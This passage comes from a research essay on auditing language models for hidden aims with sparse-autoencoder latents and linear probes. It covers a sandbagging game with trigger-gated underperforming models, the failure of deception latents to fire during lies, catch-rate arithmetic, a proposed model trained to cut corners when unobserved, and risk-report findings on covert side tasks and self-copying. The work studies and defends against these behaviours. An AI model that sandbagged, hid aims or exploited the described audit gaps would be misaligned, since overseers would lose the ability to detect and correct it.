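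DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be inaccurate, or that the model's computation of deception may be spread across many latents. A simpler possibility is that these latents, like the treachery latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, respond to the concept of deception in text rather than to a model's own lies. The earlier doubt about role-play also applies here, because the test was a party game.

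The steering result is also hard to interpret. If a latent is inactive, removing its contribution changes nothing, and pushing its direction below zero may have unpredictable effects. Absorption could leave the relevant information in other latents, in which case steering one latent at a time would fail even though the dictionary as a whole contained what the model used.

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a model 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information. They compared the latents for responses that made the trade with those for responses that refused. The two groups separated clearly in plots, including when the latents had no labels.

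This shows that a dictionary's latents can be informative even when unlabelled. But it is weak evidence that they detect deception, because executing an illegal trade isn't the same as lying about it. The available labels for the most discriminating latents concerned securities regulation, financial transactions, trade-execution code and quantity fields in data, so these latents may have tracked the responses' subject matter. The authors call their findings preliminary.

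### Latents in the sandbagging game

Sandbagging means hiding an ability, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test. In Taylor and colleagues' game, a red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were harmless. Some models also had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to mislead the auditors.

A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find which of the five models were sandbagging. Two were, listed in the table as Cedar and Oak. The team classified only one of the five correctly, and said Cedar was the only model it was confident about deploying. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

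| Method | Result | When the researchers tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on harmless models | During the game |
| Changing the prompt | Improved some harmless models as much as Cedar | During the game |
| Linear probes for deception | High on Cedar, unhelpful for Oak, and misled by double negatives | During the game |
| Training on one correct answer | Restored both sandbaggers' performance, but sometimes improved harmless models too | On Cedar during the game, on Oak afterwards |
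| Adding noise to the weights | Small, inconsistent improvements | Afterwards |
| SAE latents | Some suggestive signs, with a risk of false alarms | Afterwards |

The researchers used SAEs only after they knew which models were sandbagging, because training one for every model would have taken too long during the game. They used a public dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which the red team had made Cedar and Oak. Some of the most active latents on the tests were for programming errors, hedging and refusal, and these appeared more often for the sandbaggers than for the original Llama.

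One latent, labelled as the assistant admitting that its information might be wrong, looked particularly relevant. Its activity on tests, relative to ordinary chats, was higher in Cedar than in the original Llama or in Cedar with the trigger present. But this pattern appeared only after the researchers adjusted for lower activations on ordinary chats. The latent was not among Cedar's most active, and its strength was only weakly related to how much Cedar underperformed.

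The original Llama also had a suspicious latent. Its most active latent on the tests was labelled as the assistant explaining why it couldn't meet an unethical request, although the model was not openly refusing anything. A blue team might have accused it on this evidence. Taylor and colleagues say they remain largely divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

The linear probes did better on Cedar, where they scored higher when the model was sandbagging than when the trigger restored its performance. This suggests the activations contained relevant information. But the blue team distrusted the probes during the game, partly because it couldn't be sure what they were detecting.

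### Which explanation fits each failure

A feature audit can fail because the dictionary has no suitable latent, a latent has a misleading label, the auditor steered badly, or the information lies in what the dictionary leaves unexplained. It can also fail because the model has no variable of the kind the auditor was looking for. The explanations below are judgements, since none of the studies ran the comparisons that would show which explanation is right.

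| Failure | Explanation with the most support | Other explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deception latents stayed inactive during lies | The labels describe deception in text, not the act of lying | No latent for the act; information spread over several latents or in the residue |
| Steering those latents did not stop the lies | The chosen latents had little influence on the lie | Poor steering; absorption; a cause in the residue |
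| No latent appeared for awareness of a grader | The dictionary was too small, as Anthropic suspects | Another label; the residue; a mistake by the verbalizer |
| Latents gave only weak signs of sandbagging | The dictionary came from the original Llama, before the red team's training | Misleading labels; the residue; no variable for deliberate underperformance |

The last of these possibilities is a serious one for the sandbagging models. The red team trained them to imitate a weaker model, and Taylor and colleagues point out that they may have learned to do this reflexively, without any understanding of deliberate underperformance. The probe results for Cedar suggest that it contains at least some relevant information, but the probes could have detected something that merely accompanies sandbagging.

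The probe comparisons described earlier would show whether the signal depends on the reconstruction error or on dense latents. If the other latents hold it, an auditor could search all of them, ignoring their labels, for any that detect the behaviour. A single latent that detects it well would point to a labelling problem, while a group of weak ones would point to distributed information. If steering a labelled latent has failed, the auditor could also try steering along the probe's direction, and success would show that the labelled latent was a poor choice.

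Each study left out at least one of these tests. DeLeeuw and colleagues didn't report a probe on raw activations for the party game, so they couldn't show that the missing signal could be read from them. Taylor and colleagues had probes that responded to Cedar but didn't test them on a reconstruction. Anthropic had a verbalizer and a dictionary for the same model, but its account of the grader case doesn't separate the dictionary's error from its latents.

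### How often latents catch a hidden problem

The successes show that SAE latents can help uncover a hidden objective, warn of a malicious persona and flag real misconduct. They don't show what share of such problems latents catch. Marks and colleagues tested one model, and Wang and colleagues studied many models with much the same flaw. Anthropic reports examples that its pipeline flagged in training, but nobody knows how many similar episodes the pipeline missed. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates either, because they had only ten models and one blue team.

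To measure that share, researchers would need many models, some with different planted flaws and some harmless, and auditors who could use only latents and didn't know which models were which. A small sample would still leave a lot of uncertainty. If auditors caught ten flaws out of ten, the 95% lower bound on their true success rate would be only about 74%, and that bound would apply only to flaws like those ten.

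## What an audit that finds no suspicious latent supports

Nobody can say exactly how reassuring a clean feature audit is without knowing its detection rate, but we can work out what the reassurance depends on.

### From an active latent to an honest model

Three claims about an audit can sound alike but need different evidence:

- This latent is active on these tokens.
- No latent with a label of this kind is active in these transcripts.
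- The model is not deceiving anyone.

Anyone who has the model, the dictionary and the transcript can check whether a latent is active by encoding the activations again. The claim that no active latent has a suspicious label also depends on how accurate the labels are, which words the auditor searched for, and how strong a latent had to be to count as active. Even if true, the claim applies only to one dictionary and one set of transcripts.

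To conclude that the model isn't deceptive, the auditor has to assume five more things:

1. If the model were disposed to deceive, it would do so in these transcripts.
2. When it deceives, some variable in its activations at the audited layer reflects this.
3. The dictionary has a latent that follows this variable.
4. The latent's label describes the variable correctly.
5. The auditor looks for that label and realises that it matters.

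If any of these assumptions is false, a deceptive model and an honest one can produce the same clean result. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, make a similar argument about behavioural tests. A model that hides an aim during testing behaves the same as one that never had it, so good behaviour can't establish that the aim is absent. They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't repeat the check, or if the evidence doesn't justify inferring the claim. A safety claim based on a clean feature audit of a closed model is fragile for both reasons, unless the developer shares its dictionary and gives reasons to believe the five assumptions.

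An auditor who finds a suspicious latent can steer it, ablate it and reread the transcript, but a clean result leaves the auditor with nothing specific to test.

### How far a clean audit lowers the probability

Let q be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden aim. Let c be the catch rate, the probability that the audit flags a model that has one, and f the false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags a model that doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hidden aim after a clean audit is

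q(1 − c) / [q(1 − c) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

Suppose q is 10% and f is 5%. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden aim and 900 don't, and 855 of those 900 pass the audit. If the catch rate is 50%, 50 of the 100 models with a hidden aim also pass, and they make up 5.5% of the 905 clean results.

| Catch rate | Probability of a hidden aim after a clean audit | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
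| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |

With a catch rate of 20%, a clean audit hardly changes the original estimate of 10%. The false-alarm rate matters less than the catch rate. If it were 20% instead of 5%, a clean audit with a catch rate of 50% would leave a probability of 6.5%.

A catch rate of 50% doesn't require any step of the audit to go badly. Suppose the hidden aim is active in the transcripts, and there is a 70% chance that the dictionary has a matching latent. If it does, there is an 80% chance that the label is right, and a 90% chance that the auditor notices a correctly labelled latent. The catch rate is then

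0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.5

These three figures are made up, and no one has measured them for real models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* comes closest to measuring coverage, using artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four dictionary designs recovered 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but coverage can be far below 70% even when a dictionary explains most of the variance.

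A second team reading the same labels can improve only the chance of noticing the right one. Even if the team noticed every correctly labelled latent, the catch rate would be 56%, and the probability after a clean audit would be 4.9%. With perfect labels as well, the catch rate would be 70% and the probability 3.4%. To lower it further, the auditor would need a better dictionary or a method that doesn't depend on one.

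The product assumes that only one latent would reveal the aim. If several would, the auditor has more chances to notice, although the dictionary may lack all of them for the same reason, such as a lack of agent transcripts in its training text. The product also assumes that the audited transcripts bring out the aim. If they bring it out only half the time, the catch rate falls to about 25%, and a clean audit leaves an 8.0% probability that the model has the aim.

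### Labels that pass the usual tests

Training a larger dictionary may supply a missing latent, but it won't necessarily make the labels more accurate. A wrong label can cause a false alarm as well as a miss, while a missing latent can only cause a miss.

Researchers usually score a label by how well a language model can use it to predict where the latent fires. *Sanity Checks* tests whether a good score shows that a dictionary has learned anything meaningful. It trains dictionaries with some parts held at or near random values. One version fixes the latents' directions, another fixes the encoder's weights, and a "soft-frozen" version lets the directions move but keeps each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

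In their main comparison, fully trained dictionaries got a label score of 0.90 and dictionaries with frozen random parts got 0.87, while guessing would get 0.5. The gap is probably more than noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one dictionary for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B five times with different random seeds, and estimated that two single scores must differ by at least 0.016 to be distinguishable. But he couldn't check whether the label score tracks a dictionary's true quality, because that requires data with known features, and his artificial data contained no language for a label to describe.

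The near-match comes from the soft-frozen dictionaries, which still learned a good deal, so the result is less damaging than it first appears. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in new directions, and the encoder trained as usual. When the researchers froze the encoder completely, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. They present their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

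Some causal tests separate trained dictionaries from random ones more clearly. One such test edits a single fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that other facts, like the language people speak there, stay the same. Trained dictionaries scored about 0.73, compared with 0.57 to 0.62 for dictionaries with fully random directions and 0.63 for those with a fully random encoder. The soft-frozen dictionaries did as well as the trained ones, so even this test doesn't show that the exact directions matter. Some tests based on ablation don't work. Chanin found that two of those in SAEBench could give dictionaries lower scores the longer they trained.

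A label can also predict where a latent fires without describing what the latent does. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B by adding the direction of a latent labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself. Without steering, 87.5% of replies to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. At the strongest setting, none did, although the label suggests there would be more. At half that strength, the replies took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, but only a minority were fully coherent. A similar switch in Gemma 2 2B, from disclaimers to a collective "we", was clean.

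It is unclear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen latents and found no other coherent switch, but by the time steering changed the model's style, it had already degraded the text. The steering was also very strong, since the steering vector that produced the philosopher was about a third as long as a typical activation on the prompts. The label may therefore still be accurate at ordinary strengths.

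They also found that testing latents one at a time can mislead. The model's recipes and car instructions stayed intact when any one of three latents was suppressed, but suppressing all three at once reduced them to sentences filled with placeholder words. An auditor who had ablated each latent separately might have concluded that none of them mattered to these tasks.

To check that this wasn't just the result of a large disturbance, they pushed activations equally far in random directions. A detector for placeholder text flagged 7 of 72 outputs when the three latents were suppressed and 6 of 2,400 with random directions. So the latents' directions affect the model differently from random ones, even though their labels may be wrong.

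An auditor can check a label by steering with its latent at several strengths and comparing the effects with those of random directions of the same size. This takes many runs, so it is practical only for a shortlist of suspicious latents. A clean audit produces no shortlist, so any misleading labels belong to latents that nobody checked. The auditor could at least estimate how many labels are wrong by checking a random sample.

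### Reporting the error on the audit's own transcripts

The easiest remedy for poor coverage is to report the fraction of variance unexplained on the audited transcripts as well as on the dictionary's training text. The auditor has already computed the latents and so only needs to decode, subtract and average.

An average error can hide a much larger error on a small set of important tokens. Suppose a dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained on most tokens, but 45% on the 2% of tokens where an agent decides whether to report a mistake. If the activations vary equally on both kinds of token, the overall figure is 20.5%, barely above the figure for most tokens. Auditors should therefore report the error separately for different kinds of passage, and read the passages where it is largest.

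Auditors can also average the error vector, x − x̂. On the training text this average should be close to zero, because otherwise training could reduce the loss by adjusting the decoder's constant vector. If the average differs between test transcripts and similar ordinary ones, the activations differ in a way that the latents don't fully capture. The difference could come from a variable such as "this is a test" that is constant across the test transcripts, but it might also come from their layout.

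Neither measurement shows what the missing information is about. Both also miss a variable that has the same value throughout the training text and the audited transcripts, because the constant vector absorbs it. A small error doesn't mean the labels are right.

### Training a second dictionary on the remainder

A more informative remedy is to train a second dictionary on what the first one missed, as *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* does. The first dictionary, called an atlas, has 65,536 latents that four models share. To audit a fifth model, the researchers run the same text through all five, encode the first four models' activations with the atlas, and fit a linear map from the resulting latents to the fifth model's activations. They then train the second dictionary on the remainder, which is whatever this map fails to reconstruct.

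The atlas accounts for features that many models share, such as common words and chat formatting, so these features don't take up latents in the second dictionary. This made the planted aims easier to find. A latent for the planted aim ranked first in all six runs (two models with three random seeds each). On Mistral, the best relevant latent ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder.

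The method also found a group of latents that nobody had planted, which distinguished Qwen 2.5 from the other four models. These latents were for emergency powers, restrictions on the media and law-and-order arguments. Before any intervention, Qwen refused every prompt in one set of political questions and gave a law-and-order framing to every answer in another. Suppressing the group reduced refusals to 64% and law-and-order framing to 42%, with almost no effect on 100 unrelated prompts.

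Once the atlas exists, auditing a new model for a suspected aim takes a few hundred transcripts, a linear fit and a small dictionary. But the auditor has to label the second dictionary's latents from scratch, and needs transcripts with and without the behaviour to rank them. If all four reference models shared a trait, such as the same learned way of recognising tests, it would look normal and the second dictionary would not single it out.

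The second dictionary can also miss dense variables, because it too is sparse. In the earlier calculation, a graded variable with a variance of 0.1 stayed almost entirely in the error when λ was 1. A second dictionary with the same λ would leave it there again. With λ = 0.1, the second dictionary would capture about 80% of what remained, using two latents that together fire on about a third of tokens. The auditor would still have to work out what those two dense latents mean. The planted aims didn't test this, because they concerned specific topics, such as a dessert brand, which suit a sparse dictionary.

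### Running probes beside the latents

An auditor can also train a linear probe on raw activations for each property of interest and run it on the same transcripts as the dictionary. The auditor might set the threshold so that the probe flags, say, 1% of harmless transcripts. The most useful cases are those where the probe flags a transcript but no latent with a relevant label activates. The auditor can then run the probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations. If the probe still flags the transcript, the information is in the latents and the labels are probably at fault. If it doesn't, the information is probably in the reconstruction error.

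The main difficulty in training a probe is finding labelled examples. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the probes that Moustafa and colleagues tested were no better than guessing on unfamiliar kinds of lie. The auditor should therefore test each probe on a kind of lie that was not in its training data. A probe that passes this test still can't find a goal that nobody thought to look for.

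How much a probe adds depends on whether it misses the same models as the labels. Suppose each method catches 50% of models with a hidden aim and falsely flags 5% of those without one. If their mistakes are independent, a clean result from both lowers the probability of a hidden aim from 10% to 3.0%. If the probe misses exactly the same models as the labels, its clean result adds hardly any reassurance to theirs.

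### Planting a dense variable

None of the audits described so far used a flaw that its designers had made dense. The most direct way to find out how much density matters would be to plant such a flaw in a model organism and see whether auditors find it:

1. Train a model to estimate, from many small clues during a long task, how likely a person is to check its work. Reward it for cutting corners when the estimate is low.
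2. Use a probe on raw activations to confirm that the estimate has a graded value on most tokens, and steer along the probe's direction to confirm that it affects behaviour. If the model stores the estimate at only a few tokens, the variable isn't dense.
3. Train other models to cut corners only after a rare phrase, and some harmless models with odd habits.
4. Give all the models to auditors who can read only labelled latents and don't know which models are which.
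5. For each miss, check whether any latent follows the planted variable, whether its label is right, and whether the auditors saw it.

Comparing the catch rates for dense flaws and rare triggers would show how much harder an audit is when the flaw is dense. The final step would replace the current guesses for the three factors in the catch rate with estimates.

The test needs many models to give a precise answer. If auditors caught 10 of 20 dense flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would be 27% to 73%. With the same 10% prior and 5% false-alarm rate, the probability that a model has such a flaw after a clean audit would then be between 3.1% and 7.8%. The result might also not apply to flaws that arise naturally, because a model could represent those quite differently.

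A test of the dictionary alone would take less compute because it wouldn't require training new language models. Researchers could add a graded signal along a chosen direction to recorded activations, retrain the dictionary and look for a latent that follows the signal. But the result would depend on how strong they made the signal, and nobody knows how strong a real variable of this kind would be.

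### Three views of how far to rely on dictionaries

Anthropic treats dictionaries as one source of evidence among several. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, it tried SAE features alongside attribution graphs and activation oracles. The argument for using several methods is that one can detect what another misses.

Behavioural tests and feature audits may well miss different problems, and a distinction in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, suggests how this could work for dense variables. In coherent misalignment, misaligned computation influences most of a model's actions, while in context-dependent misalignment only certain situations trigger it. Anthropic expects behavioural tests to be better at finding coherent misalignment, because more inputs bring it out. A sparse dictionary may be better at representing something that switches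 on rarely, provided that its training text and the audited transcripts include the right situations. Coherent misalignment need not be dense, however, since a variable could influence every conversation while being active on only a few tokens in each.

Other researchers prefer methods they can judge by results on practical tasks, such as probes. Seth and Sankarapu describe Google DeepMind moving toward such methods and away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They want developers to give outside evaluators evidence from linear probes, comparisons of a model before and after training, and activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see what changes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes rarely beat ordinary ones, which supports this preference. Researchers can also measure a probe's catch rate and false-alarm rate on labelled examples, but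 those rates apply only to the kinds of deception for which examples exist.

A third view is that researchers should aim for a full decomposition, an account of everything a model computes. With one, they could say that a model contains no deceptive aim without first guessing what form it might take. Neither probes nor partial dictionaries can support such a claim. No current method comes close to a full decomposition. The error of the largest dictionaries doesn't appear to be approaching zero, and even a perfect dictionary for one layer wouldn't reveal a rule in the weights that no transcript had triggered. Seth and Sankarapu think that evidence from inside a model is necessary to show that it has no hidden objective, but that interpretability isn't mature enough to provide that evidence on its own.

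Using several methods has the strongest case for a developer who has to decide now, because full decomposition isn't available and the developer can't look for unexpected aims with probes alone. But this case depends on the methods failing on different models, which nobody has measured.

### The weight Anthropic gave to internal evidence

Anthropic used such evidence in its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview. It concluded, with moderate confidence, that the model had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. It rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

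Interpretability played a small part in this conclusion. Anthropic relied mainly on its alignment audit, monitoring of training and internal use, experience with earlier models, and tests of the model's ability to act covertly. When discussing earlier models, it says it was "further reassured" by limited white-box investigation. Its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 similarly listed internal monitoring, security controls and alignment audits as Anthropic's current mitigations.

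Anthropic gave more weight to one white-box method, steering against evaluation awareness. This was its second source of evidence, after data from real internal use, when arguing that the model's good behaviour wasn't merely a result of recognising tests. The steering used vectors, so it didn't depend on SAE labels. Anthropic acknowledges having no direct evidence that this steering would reliably expose misalignment that appears only when the model believes a situation is real.

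Anthropic says that when an assessment finds no sign of a hidden goal, the model may have no such goal, it may have hidden the goal, or the assessment may not have brought it out clearly enough. Anthropic considers deliberate hiding unlikely because the model is poor at keeping secrets. In one set of tests, it completed a secret side task undetected only about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length. It also couldn't reliably protect a password in long conversations.

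This argument doesn't apply to a feature audit. Poor secret-keeping makes behavioural evidence more convincing because a model needs skill to keep an aim out of its reasoning and behaviour. But a dictionary can fail to capture a variable without any skill on the model's part, so poor secret-keeping doesn't make an absence of suspicious labels more convincing.

Anthropic has tested its auditing process on deliberately misaligned models in four exercises, and the process missed the model in the latest one. That model introduced bugs into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The audit didn't recreate those conditions. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour. In an earlier exercise, an automated audit identified 7 of 10 unusual behaviours that researchers had created by instructing the model. These results are the closest the report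 comes to a catch rate, but they measure an auditing process that relies heavily on behaviour, so they don't give a catch rate for labelled latents.

Anthropic identified six ways in which Mythos Preview might cause serious harm. It rated the model's apparent lack of any tendency to attempt them as a moderate mitigating factor for five, and as a weak one for the sixth, setting up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company. These ratings may since have changed for newer models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a 186-page edition of the risk report that Anthropic published in August.
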